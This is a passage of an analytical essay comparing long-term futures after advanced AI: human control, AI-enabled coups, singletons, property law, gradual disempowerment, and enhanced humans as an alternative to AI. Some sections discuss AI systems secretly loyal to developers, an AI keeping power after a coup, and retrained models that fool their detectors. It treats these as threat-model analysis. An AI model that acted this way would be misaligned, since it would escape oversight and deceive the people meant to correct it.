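These definitions describe end states and give little idea of whether they would last. They also leave out a lot about the humans involved. For example, an enslaved god could serve an elected world government or a dozen executives, with very different outcomes for everyone else.

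### Machines that serve everyone

Most people probably hope for an outcome in which machines do most of the work and humans collectively decide what it is for. This outcome lasts as long as the machines carry out their instructions and public institutions control the important machines. The essay series The Intelligence Curse compares the human role to that of a chief executive, who can run a company even if someone on the staff is better at each part of the job. As AI improves, people would move from doing the work to delegating it, owning the results and setting the values.

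Supervision is the weak point in human control. A person who spends 40 hours a week overseeing 1,000 AI systems can give each one only 2.4 minutes a week, and so will have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that close oversight may fail because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. Humans would still sign every order, but they would mostly be approving AI recommendations.

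Shareholders face a milder version of this problem, and they respond by hiring auditors and replacing managers whose results disappoint them. Humans could similarly have AI systems from rival developers check one another. That helps only if the systems don't share the same faults and people can still tell good results from bad. It also doesn't prevent a different failure, in which the machines stay perfectly obedient to a small number of people.

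### A few humans ruling through machines

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Machines could take over their jobs, which would remove this limit on the state's power.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. An AI developer could supply governments and armies with systems that are secretly loyal to its own executives. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else. A regime that came to power in these ways wouldn't have to keep thousands of officers content. It could still break down if the rulers quarrelled,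 died without an agreed successor or faced another state with equally capable AI.

A reader commenting online on *AI-enabled coups* gave another reason to think that such a regime would be fragile. People who seize power through AI have to trust it, and they can't easily use other humans to control it. If the AI has goals of its own, it could keep the power. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else, because a coup that ended this way would leave the AI in charge.

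The best defence against a small group seizing power is for other people to have capable AI too. If courts, legislatures, armies and competing firms can all use comparable systems, no small group has the lead it needs. The Intelligence Curse therefore argues for spreading AI widely and criticises proposals to concentrate it for the sake of safety, such as a global regulator with power over model training or a single national project. A government with a monopoly on AI would also control the economy and no longer need its citizens' labour. The essays note that Marxist-Leninist theory promised a temporary dictatorship that would wither away, but in practice it gave Stalin his power.

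Their alternative is to build defences first, for example by screening DNA orders and using AI to rewrite insecure software, so that wide access becomes safe enough. As with wide access to enhancement, this works only if defences improve faster than attacks.

The plan also depends on time. The essays assume that people with AI tools will outperform AI alone for at least a few years. They cite a trend by which AI would take almost seven years to be able to complete, with 80% accuracy, tasks that take a person a month. By METR's late-2026 trend, it would take about eight months, because AI can already do week-long tasks and the length of task it can do doubles every 3.6 months. The two figures may assume different success rates, and AI may take longer to master work that needs judgement, but the time available is probably shorter than the essays assumed.

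### One superintelligence or many

A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, meant it to cover a world democracy or a tyranny as well as an AI. Tegmark's gatekeeper, protector god and benevolent dictator are all singletons. In a multipolar outcome, several powers remain and none can dictate to the rest.

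A superintelligent singleton would last because nobody could challenge it, whether or not people could accept its rule. Any mistake in its goals would therefore be permanent. Even a gatekeeper, which would do little beyond preventing a second superintelligence, would bind every later generation, including one that had learned how to build a second superintelligence safely. A singleton could still break down if its goals changed as it modified itself, or if it failed to detect a rival in time.

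It may be hard for one mind to get that far ahead. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines a decisive strategic advantage as an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. This requires predicting what they will do, and the computing required grows quickly as one looks further ahead. If each further step doubled it, a mind with 1,000 times as much computing power as its rivals could look only about ten steps further than they could, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Takahashi concludes that a mind would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other, which it might have if it controlled most of the world's supply or could keep improving its own hardware.

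The speed of light is another limit. A mind with parts on opposite sides of the Earth would wait about 0.13 seconds for a signal to travel there and back. This delay matters in a contest between machines, but it gives people no advantage, because Takahashi puts the human brain's response time at about 0.1 seconds.

These limits make a singleton less likely but do not rule it out. A mind that got ahead by luck might make its lead permanent before the others caught up. Takahashi also assumes that new technology reaches competitors after a certain time, which favours a world of many powers. A developer that kept its methods secret for long enough would have a better chance of securing a lasting lead.

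If no single machine becomes dominant, Takahashi expects either a balance among superintelligences or an "ecosystem" of interdependent systems that people could not switch off, just as they could not switch off the internet. Neither outcome would guarantee people's safety, since they might be the weakest party. Humans would need some rule that the machines had reasons to follow, and property law is the leading candidate.

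### Coexistence under property law

In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, more capable minds run the economy, and humans live on rent, dividends and interest without having to be useful to anyone.

If human holdings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 10%, then after t years the holdings are 1.05ᵗ times as large, but the human share of the economy has fallen to (1.05/1.10)ᵗ of what it was.

| Years | Human holdings (start = 1) | Economy (start = 1) | Human share, compared with the start |
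|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 63% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 31% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 117 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 132 | 13,781 | 0.95% |

Humans could lose most of their share of wealth without theft, because machines save more. If all capital earns 10% a year, and humans spend half of their return while the machines reinvest everything, then after 50 years humans are about 11 times richer but have about a tenth of their former share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people keep their wealth in absolute terms while losing influence over what the economy does.

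People's sense of their own wealth would depend on what they wanted to buy. Manufactured goods would probably get cheaper, but machines also need land, energy and raw materials, so those could become more expensive. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, human property would buy only about a tenth as much land as before, even after growing elevenfold. People who already owned land would do well, but those who had lived on wages and owned nothing would get no benefit from the growth of human property.

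The economist Robin Hanson argues in a blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that law would protect human property owners. Most of his students wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill, while experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups should have cared more about law. He compares humans among vastly more capable robots to retirees in a foreign country, who have few skills to offer but have property to live on. Someone choosing where to retire would look for low prices, friends and safety from theft, and would care much less about the locals' answers to a survey of their values. If robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, he argues, humans could have a long and prosperous future. Their "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable, if not central,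 place in a very rich world.

His case gets stronger as the human share of property shrinks. Suppose humans owned everything at the start. After 50 years, seizing all human property would make the other owners about 11% richer, which 13 months of growth would do anyway. After 100 years, the seizure would be worth about five weeks of growth. Machines that relied on their own property law would have little reason to damage it for so small a gain. The danger of seizure is probably greatest in the early decades, when humans still own a great deal but may already be too weak to defend it.

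The hardest part of the argument to secure is that humans and AI agents would live under "the same law". In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others, human or not. That would give them an interest in courts that work for AI agents, but not necessarily in courts that work for humans. European settlers in North America, for example, had an elaborate law of property among themselves while they took land from Indigenous peoples, and this didn't undermine the settlers' own titles.

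Humans would be safer if no clear boundary separated them from machines than if they were an obvious class of idle landlords, because machines would find it harder to single them out. In a world of humans, cyborgs, uploads and machines of very different abilities, a rule that let the strong take from the weakest would alarm the next weakest. It would also help if humans and machines owned shares in the same companies, because confiscating some owners' shares would unsettle the rest.

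The comparison with retirement is also incomplete. Younger citizens protect pensioners' property partly because many have retired parents and they expect to grow old themselves. Machines will never become elderly humans, so they would not share that expectation.

One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* commented that the law would have to prevent centralised power, since for thousands of years rulers had used small advantages to oppress nearly everyone else. Hanson's argument does seem to need a world with several centres of power, because a single dominant power would have no equals to share a law with, and human property would last only as long as its goodwill. Another reader asked why engineers who could make machines value obedience to the law wouldn't also give them other good values. Hanson could reply that law needs less agreement than values do, because selfish people also obey it when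 they fear punishment. But once machines are far stronger than people, only other machines could punish them.

People could also lose property without anyone breaking the law. Cleverer parties could draft contracts that humans signed without understanding, or a legislature could raise taxes on owners whose support it no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who raised the possibility in 2018 that humans might become too weak to preserve their property rights. They also cite Millidge (2025), who notes that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The aristocrats are a better example of losing influence than of losing property, since many kept their estates for generations.

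Tegmark's egalitarian utopia avoids disputes over ownership by abolishing property. But someone has to keep paying the guaranteed income, and humans without work or property would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped. On balance, shared law could plausibly protect humans for a long time if power stays divided and many machines depend on the same courts. It would protect their wealth better than their influence, and would give almost no protection to people who own nothing.

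### Merger

Some people hope to avoid depending on machines by merging with them. Implants could connect people closely to AI systems, or emulation could turn people into artificial minds. Merging would give the most power to those who did it first and most completely. Everyone else, perhaps including their relatives, would still live alongside minds more capable than their own.

The Intelligence Curse recommends non-invasive brain-computer interfaces as a way to keep people effective as overseers and managers of AI. The difficulty is that the brain is slow. Suppose that a share h of a merged mind's work has to pass through the biological brain, and that the machine part does the rest k times as fast as a person could. The whole mind then works

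1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times as fast as a person. If h is 10% and k is 1,000, the result is about 10. Cutting h to 1% raises it to 91, while a purely artificial mind gets the full 1,000. Merged people who compete with machines, or with one another, are therefore under pressure to leave less and less to the brain. They might end up like constitutional monarchs, who approve every law and decide almost nothing.

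Emulation removes this bottleneck because the whole mind runs on a computer. In a 2016 book that Kulveit and colleagues summarise, Hanson imagined an economy of emulated people that runs too fast for anyone else to compete. Competition would fill it mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Minds of human origin would be in charge, but they would come from a tiny part of humanity. For merger to spread power widely, access would have to be cheap and something would have to limit the competition.

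### Humans as wards

Humans could also survive without work or power if more capable minds chose to keep them. Tegmark's zookeeper scenario is an unhappy version of this, and humans living as pampered pets is a more comfortable one. Keeping humans would be cheap. If the economy grew to 117 times its present size, less than 1% of its output would match today's entire world output.

If an AI kept humans comfortable the way people keep pets, the arrangement would last only as long as the AI stayed interested in them. That interest might come from affection, curiosity or a goal its designers had given it. A single AI in secure control could maintain the arrangement indefinitely. An AI with rivals might not be able to, because rivals that spent nothing on humans could grow slightly faster and eventually displace it.

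### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose power without any takeover, through what they call gradual disempowerment. People usually imagine a sudden takeover by a machine or by a small group that controlled one.

Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, pay taxes and carry on customs, so they tend to collapse if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

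In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending amounts to about 70% of output. Firms therefore need people as workers, and the workers' wages pay for what the firms sell. If AI did nearly all cognitive work more cheaply, firms would depend less on people both as workers and as customers. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Employers and students would stop investing in skills they expected AI to acquire, which would make AI harder to do without. Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In one simplified model, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

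Culture has depended on people to carry it on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful customs could get. If AI systems create and spread much of the culture, ideas that suit machines could survive even when they harm humans. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

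States have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they extended education and political rights partly for that reason. Governments that live on oil revenue rely less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. The same would be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI profits and kept order with AI. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing laws meant.

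Each loss speeds the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which loosen the rules and make attitudes friendlier, and so bring in more profit. Remedies can also make things worse. If the state pays everyone an income after wages disappear, people have money again, but they lose political leverage because the government now supports them instead of depending on their taxes. All this can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as managers, voters and ministers keep choosing whatever works better or costs less.

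The process could stop at a point where humans are rich but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues fear it might continue until people can't afford basic necessities, and think it could plausibly end in extinction. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets, but expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain by evading them.

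### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but people have usually acted on what they believed was coming. For example, if enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they can bring down even a sound one by withdrawing their money. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could set off mass movements and major conflicts before AI became capable of what people feared. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

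This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though resistance might not succeed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries which restrict AI may fall behind those that don't, and that AI-run security forces could stop unrest before it had any effect. Conflict could also help a small group seize power if a frightened public accepted emergency rule.

General strikes and mutinies work because economies need workers and armies need soldiers. People who act while they are still needed could slow or reverse their loss of influence. If they wait for proof of that loss, they will have few means left to reverse it.

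AI could also help people resist in time. A competent adviser could warn its users that a policy would weaken them, and millions of advisers could help their users agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests. These would help only if they put their users first, which the companies selling them might not want.

### How much work AI has replaced

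To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular content created by humans. METR's narrower findings from 2026 bear on whether AI is replacing human work. Even at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, staff still worked mainly with AI assistance, and AI had not replaced them. The models failed to design useful AI evaluations, which suggests that work requiring judgement may depend on people for longest.

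It is much harder to infer who made the decisions. An employee who accepts nearly everything an AI system suggests still counts as working with assistance, even if the system made most of the choices.

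## Enhanced humans or artificial minds as the holders of power

Unenhanced humans who expect to lose their lead may still care a great deal about who overtakes them. Some of the people most afraid of artificial superintelligence think humanity would be much safer with enhanced humans. Others reply that enhanced humans would be harder to control than an AI and just as able to push everyone else aside.

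### The proposal to enhance researchers first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement on the book's website, describes what they would try instead. Governments would first shut down the leading AI companies. Researchers would then have years or decades to work on the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI whose goals are safe for people. Some of them would be more intelligent than anyone alive today.

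Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is solvable, but they don't think today's scientists can reliably tell a real solution from an attractive wrong one. They compare these scientists to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. Unlike the alchemists' mistakes, a mistake about superintelligence might wipe out humanity. They think handing the problem to an AI wouldn't help, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. People one or two steps smarter than Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting flawed ideas to work.

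Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced humans because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and because the smartest humans already share the basic social motives of the rest. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that worrying about a power grab is entirely reasonable, but they consider the problem manageable if the enhanced researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

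These conditions fit some methods of enhancement much better than others. An adult can have a record of altruism, but the methods with the largest estimated gains work on embryos, which have none. The plan also gives enhanced humans the temporary role of building a superintelligence, which would then be the most capable mind in the world. If they were selfish or mistaken about what other people need, the superintelligence could make those flaws permanent.

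### Millidge's case against enhanced humans

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a November 2025 essay that strongly enhanced humans would pose a worse alignment problem than AI does. He calls these people, whose IQs might reach 300 or more, a successor species. He admits the number is an uncertain extrapolation, but thinks millions of people as intelligent as past geniuses would change the world almost as much.

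Laboratories would make eggs and sperm in unlimited numbers, edit and select the embryos, and grow them in artificial wombs. Millidge very roughly assumes a cost of $100,000 per child, about the price of IVF with a surrogate. A trillion dollars, the scale of spending on data centres, would then produce 10 million enhanced children a year, about as many as all the births in China. Once they grew up, everyone else would quickly come to depend on their decisions. If their values were bad, he expects either gradual disempowerment or extinction, as with AI.

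He then compares what overseers could do about bad values in each case.

| Task for overseers | With an AI | With an enhanced human |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how the mind works | Developers know the learning algorithm, the training data and the rewards | Nobody knows how the brain learns, or how genes shape personality in detail |
| Read its thoughts | They can read its written reasoning and partly decode its internal signals, perhaps without its noticing | Brain scans are crude and the person notices them |
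| Control what it learns | They choose the data and can keep it in simulations | Children find their own information and may learn the opposite of the lesson |
| Stop it or go back | They can pause it or restore an earlier copy | Impossible |
| Correct a bad trait | They can retrain it or edit it directly | Only blunt rewards and punishments |
| Repeat a good result | They can make exact copies | Every person develops differently, even a clone |

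Millidge thinks human motives make this lack of control dangerous. People want power and status, and they tend to become corrupt when they gain wealth or power. Clever sociopaths can also plot in secret for years. He asks what a society would do if a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be sociopaths with IQs of 300. It could execute them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash them, and all of these would lead towards dystopia. The only advantage he grants this path is time, since the first enhanced children would serve as a warning and society would have 10 to 20 years to prepare before they had much influence.

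The table is right about access, but access may not produce safety. Millidge partly admits this when he says that developers who retrain an AI until a problem seems to disappear have either removed the problem or ended up with a system that fools their detector. Restoring an old copy helps only if somebody notices the fault while they can still switch the system off. Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute his claim that people understand AI systems well. They argue that developers grow these systems instead of designing them, and that the resulting minds are inscrutable.

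It also matters who can correct an AI. The company that owns it can pause and edit it, but most people can't, and the company can use that same control to turn the AI against everyone else. For an ordinary person, Millidge's comparison is therefore between enhanced humans whom nobody controls and machines controlled by a few strangers.

### Whether similar minds would have similar values

Kaarel Hänni wrote *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* as a reply to Millidge. He thinks that for at least the next hundred years, humanity should enhance people instead of building smarter machines. He gives only the advantages of enhancing people and doesn't weigh them against those of AI.

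Hänni argues first from similarity. Small changes in how a mind is made should usually produce small changes in its values. Humanity's present values are fairly good, so the values of a somewhat enhanced humanity should be fairly good too. He compares this to archery. People drew the target of good values around where human arrows had landed, so similar arrows shot in a similar way should land near it. An AI differs from present humans far more than an enhanced human would, in both its construction and its upbringing.

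The similarity argument works for a small change but gives little support for many changes added together. Suppose a change of size d alters a mind's values by at most L × d, where L measures how sensitive values are to the way the mind is built. After n such changes, the values may have moved by up to n × L × d. Each generation could closely resemble its parents, while the tenth cared little about people like those who started the programme. The argument therefore makes a gain of two standard deviations in a few thousand researchers much easier to defend than an IQ of 300.

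Millidge denies that humans have any special connection to human values. He thinks the morals people most want to preserve are mainly cultural, and that AI systems can learn them from text. But enhanced children would learn them too, from their families as well as from books. And it is possible to know what others approve of without caring about it, as the clever sociopaths Millidge describes do.

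He also points out that values have changed greatly even without enhancement, and that most past societies would regard today's morals as a decline. Hänni accepts change if it comes from people reflecting and understanding more, and distinguishes this from handing the future to a new kind of mind. Millidge says the idea that past changes were progress is unfalsifiable, since there is no independent standard to measure them by. Unenhanced humans can partly avoid this dispute, because they only need their superiors to keep a few commitments, above all not to kill people or take what they live on. Hänni notes that most humans hold these commitments today.

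There is little evidence on how intelligence itself affects values. In the discussion of Hänni's essay, Benson-Tilsen guesses that more intelligent people seek power slightly less, and says he has never seen a scientific or statistical argument for the opposite. Another participant recalled a paper in which more intelligent people were better at holding on to false views, but withdrew the point because the result had not replicated. Even a solid finding about people with IQs of 130 would be weak evidence about people whose intelligence is far beyond the present human range.

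Similarity doesn't have to make every individual safe. One reader of Hänni's essay would accept 1% of enhanced people being psychopaths, because the others could deal with them. If a thousand enhanced people each have an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, there will almost certainly be a few dangerous ones, about ten on average, and the other 990 or so can restrain them. A thousand copies of one AI with a 1% chance of being dangerous have the same average, but there is a 99% chance that none are dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are, with nobody left to stop them. The varied humans are therefore safer against a takeover, while the identical copies are safer if one dangerous mind is enough to cause a catastrophe.

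However, enhanced people would not be fully independent of one another. If laboratories used the same genetic score for all of them, an error in the score would affect them all. The same reader suggested that a score's data might include many people who had cheated on their intelligence tests, in which case selection could favour cheating. To address shared errors, he imagined retiring and leaving the future to about ten enhanced clones of himself, each with different genetic variants changed.

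### Work and a shared environment

Hänni also expects enhanced humans to still need ordinary workers. A capable AI would be very cheap to copy, while an enhanced human takes years to raise and needs as much food as anyone else. Millidge's programme would produce 200 million enhanced people in twenty years. In a world of about 8 billion, that is one person in forty, so they couldn't do all the work themselves.

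This holds only while AI remains limited. If enhanced people build machines that do most work more cheaply, unenhanced people will lose their jobs anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to build such machines eventually. Being useful also does little to protect people who can't refuse to work. Slave owners, for example, needed labour badly and took it by force.

Hänni also cites shared bodily needs as a reason. Enhanced and unenhanced humans breathe the same air and survive in the same range of temperatures, so the enhanced could not easily make the Earth unlivable for others without harming themselves. Software could run in a very different environment. Hänni argues similarly that a law that stops clever people from tricking the parents of an enhanced child out of their property would naturally protect the Amish too.

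People who need the same things have a reason to protect what they can't divide, such as the atmosphere, but they may take what can be divided from each other. Settlers, for example, took farmland from other peoples because they needed the same soil and water. Hänni himself imagines enhanced humans who live under a huge dome and kill everyone outside by pollution or war. He says this would be very bad but would still be a human future, which he considers important. It may be important for humanity as a whole, but it wouldn't help the unenhanced people outside the dome.

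### Slow growth and divided ownership

Two of the other advantages Hänni describes concern how power would shift. Enhancement would be slow because the human gene pool contains a limited number of useful variants, skulls can't grow much, and experiments on children are expensive and may be immoral or illegal. People would therefore have more time to think about each step, and governments that work at human speed could keep up. The United States would hold five presidential elections in the twenty years between the birth of the first strongly enhanced children and their first serious research.

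A slow pace gives people time to act, but they might not use it. It also delays corrections, because a mistake in embryo selection might not show until the children were adults, and by then another twenty years of children could have the same fault. The pace might also speed up, since the first enhanced adults could use their ability to improve the methods.

Hänni also argues that nobody would own enhanced humans. They would grow up in different families, schools and countries, and chains of people who cared about one another would link them to nearly everyone. An AI company, by contrast, could improve its systems inside one laboratory and keep control of the result.

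This is probably his best argument for unenhanced humans, because it doesn't require the enhanced to be unusually kind. They would disagree, compete and need allies, some of whom would be unenhanced. But the argument assumes that parents decide whether to have enhanced children. In Millidge's version, artificial wombs produce millions of children a year, and a government or company that fed, housed and educated them could give them a common loyalty.

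Hänni's argument, which finds safety in people being scattered throughout society, also fits badly with Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to first enhance a select team of researchers inside one institution. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons why human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, Benson-Tilsen warns that a large early cohort could form a close community. Its members might make the same mistakes, criticise one another too little and persuade the public to trust them too much. A select team would get more done than scattered individuals, but would be more prone to these problems.

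### How humans have treated weaker humans

Hänni notes that most people consider it very wrong to kill or rob others, that some steps in human evolution made people kinder to unrelated strangers, and that people empathise more easily with those who resemble them. This is true of humans today, who live under laws and among others of roughly equal strength, but unenhanced humans need to know how people behave without those conditions.

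Humans have a poor record of treating people they have power over. Traders shipped more than 12 million Africans across the Atlantic as slaves. Enslavers and enslaved had the same brain architecture and the same emotions, and nothing suggests that they differed in natural ability. The enslavers' advantage was in weapons, ships and organisation. Many justified themselves by falsely claiming that Africans were less intelligent. Enhanced humans could truthfully make a similar claim about unenhanced ones, and might find it a more convincing excuse.

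The same history contains some evidence for Hänni. The British Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, although enslaved people had no vote. Campaigners moved by sympathy and religion played a large part, so people can come to care about those who have little power over them. But help came late, and partly because enslaved people could still revolt, which made slavery harder to maintain. Parliament also compensated the owners and gave the freed people nothing.

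Human treatment of animals is a harsher precedent for a large gap in intelligence. A commenter in *Biological superintelligence* cites factory farms and fish farms as examples of how humans used their greater intelligence, and expects similar horrors from "biological superbrains". Unenhanced humans would start from a better position than animals because they could argue their case and would have relatives among the enhanced. That position would weaken if the enhanced became a separate group.

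Some writers doubt that we should favour human rulers by default. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, has little faith that human nature is kinder than an unaligned AI. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, finds it unclear whether human control would carry more or less risk of vast suffering than control by such an AI. There could still be enormous cruelty if humans keep power. But Barnett and Vinding are asking which future would be better for all beings that can suffer or have preferences. Unenhanced humans in particular may fare differently, because an AI could be indifferent to whether any of them exist.

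Unenhanced humans would probably be safer under enhanced humans than under artificial minds, provided the enhancement is moderate, happens through ordinary families and comes while AI is still restricted. The unenhanced would then have relatives among the powerful, work to offer and time to object. They would lack most of these safeguards under a generation with IQs of 300 raised by a single government, and Millidge's warning would largely apply to such a generation.

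### Whether more intelligent people would prevent extinction

Enhanced humans could also affect whether dangerous AI appears at all. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that they would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. One of his arguments relies on the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose bias towards the status quo. Under this test, anyone who opposes raising some quantity should say whether lowering it would be better and, if not, why the present level is best.

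1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction from AI.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best for avoiding that risk.
3. Raising intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk.

He says this argument isn't a proof. Its opening claim is the most doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity would take longer to invent dangerous AI and might never manage it. It would also be worse at regulating AI or making it safe, so the claim may still be true, but it needs an argument. In part 2 he adds that the present level of intelligence might be the best available because laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology.

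Several of his other arguments concern motives. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and making society richer, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. A participant in the discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* describes the choice as between a supergenius "non-social alien" and many genius humans, who would be safer and provide most of the same benefits. More intelligent AI developers might also understand the danger to themselves sooner. If many obviously more capable people warned against building such a system, its developers would find it harder to tell themselves that their critics didn't understand the technology.

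In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues the other side, assuming that enhancement is open to everyone and adds around 30 to 50 IQ points. Enhanced people might join the race to build AI, which offers money, status and interesting puzzles. They would speed up theoretical AI research most, since it depends on difficult ideas. Governments would also find this research the hardest to regulate, because people can do much of it on ordinary computers. Enhancement would speed up regulation less, since regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and resisting lobbyists. Alignment research may also gain less than AI research because it offers fewer useful experiments, is harder to divide among many people, and requires patience and humility as well as a high IQ.

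Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they arrive after 15 and 30 years. The dangerous AI still comes first, and it comes 15 years sooner. In general, if alignment needs A years and dangerous AI needs C years, and enhancement multiplies their speeds by a and c, alignment is finished first only if

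a/c > A/C.

In the example, enhancement would have to help alignment more than twice as much as it helped AI development. Halting AI development makes C larger, so the condition is easier to meet. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares insist on the halt first and say their plan can't run alongside an AI race.

Benson-Tilsen also worries about people becoming more capable without becoming wiser. A three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control would be a disaster. One commenter on part 2 thinks there is already evidence of this problem. He roughly estimates that 11 million people have IQs above 145, and says almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Someone replied that the count was far too high, but a smaller number wouldn't change the argument much. The commenter also assumes that these people have judged the risk badly, when some may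 have considered it and reasonably disagreed, or had no opportunity to help. In *New cause area*, from March 2026, Benson-Tilsen still says he thinks amplification would reduce the risk but isn't sure.

### The objection from delay

Enhanced children would need two decades to grow up, and nobody yet has a method for strongly enhancing them. One estimate in the discussion of part 2 is that spending $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly produce such methods in five to ten years. Millidge estimates that wide use would take 15 to 30 years, and that it would take at least 40 to 50 years for enhanced people to transform science.

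Benson-Tilsen concedes in his 2026 *FAQ* on this objection that enhancing children would be almost useless if AI capable of taking over the world arrived within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He thinks current systems get most of their ability by copying what humans have already worked out, and are still poor at forming new concepts. METR's finding in late 2026 that AI systems had weak judgement gives this view some support, while the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete counts against it.

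He also argues that even a small chance of a long wait makes the work worthwhile. Suppose that such AI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, and that enhanced people would permanently remove the danger in year 50. If extra funding let them do so in year 40, it would prevent the disasters that would otherwise have happened in between. Their probability is

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰.

Benson-Tilsen works this out for annual chances of 5% and 10%. The table adds a lower and a higher one.

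| Annual chance of arrival | Even odds of arrival within | Chance of no arrival in 40 years | Risk removed by succeeding ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.01 |

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a great deal of money, so the argument holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. But the figures in the last column are correct only if enhanced people are certain to succeed. If their chance were one in three, the 5.2 points would fall to 1.7. The calculation also leaves out the risk from any dangerous research that enhanced people speed up, and that risk could outweigh the whole benefit. However, if a halt to AI development reduced the annual chance from 10% to 2%, the same ten years would be worth more than eight times as much.

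## Equal rights and moral status among unequal minds

Superior minds might take away ordinary people's rights out of greed or indifference, or for reasons they could defend. Societies already restrict the choices of children and of some adults with cognitive disabilities, and people use animals in ways they would not use one another. Anyone who thinks these practices are justified needs to explain why the same reasons wouldn't one day apply to unenhanced humans.

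### Wikler's argument about liberty

In a 2009 book chapter, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. Hanson (2009) quotes the main passages in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler starts from people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, who often don't feel slow on certain farms but do as soon as they move to a city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but the city is harder because the majority has arranged it to suit itself. People who can't cope there need supervision, and society takes away some of their rights to protect them. Wikler then applies the same reasoning to a cleverer majority.

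1. A society may limit the liberty of people who can't manage ordinary life safely, to protect them and others.
2. How much ability a person needs in order to manage depends on how demanding ordinary life is.
3. The majority may arrange society to suit itself, even if this makes life too demanding for some people.
4. An enhanced majority would make life more demanding.
5. Many people of normal ability today would then be unable to manage safely.
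6. The enhanced majority could therefore justly limit those people's liberties.

Wikler accepts the conclusion. He says humane governments preserve as much free choice as safety allows, but he denies that everyone has an inalienable right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement bad for the less talented. He also asks whether people have good reason to distrust self-appointed guardians or simply dislike the idea of being under guardianship themselves. Hanson calls this a test for paternalists, because those who think their superior minds entitle them to run other people's lives should accept the same treatment from enhanced people.

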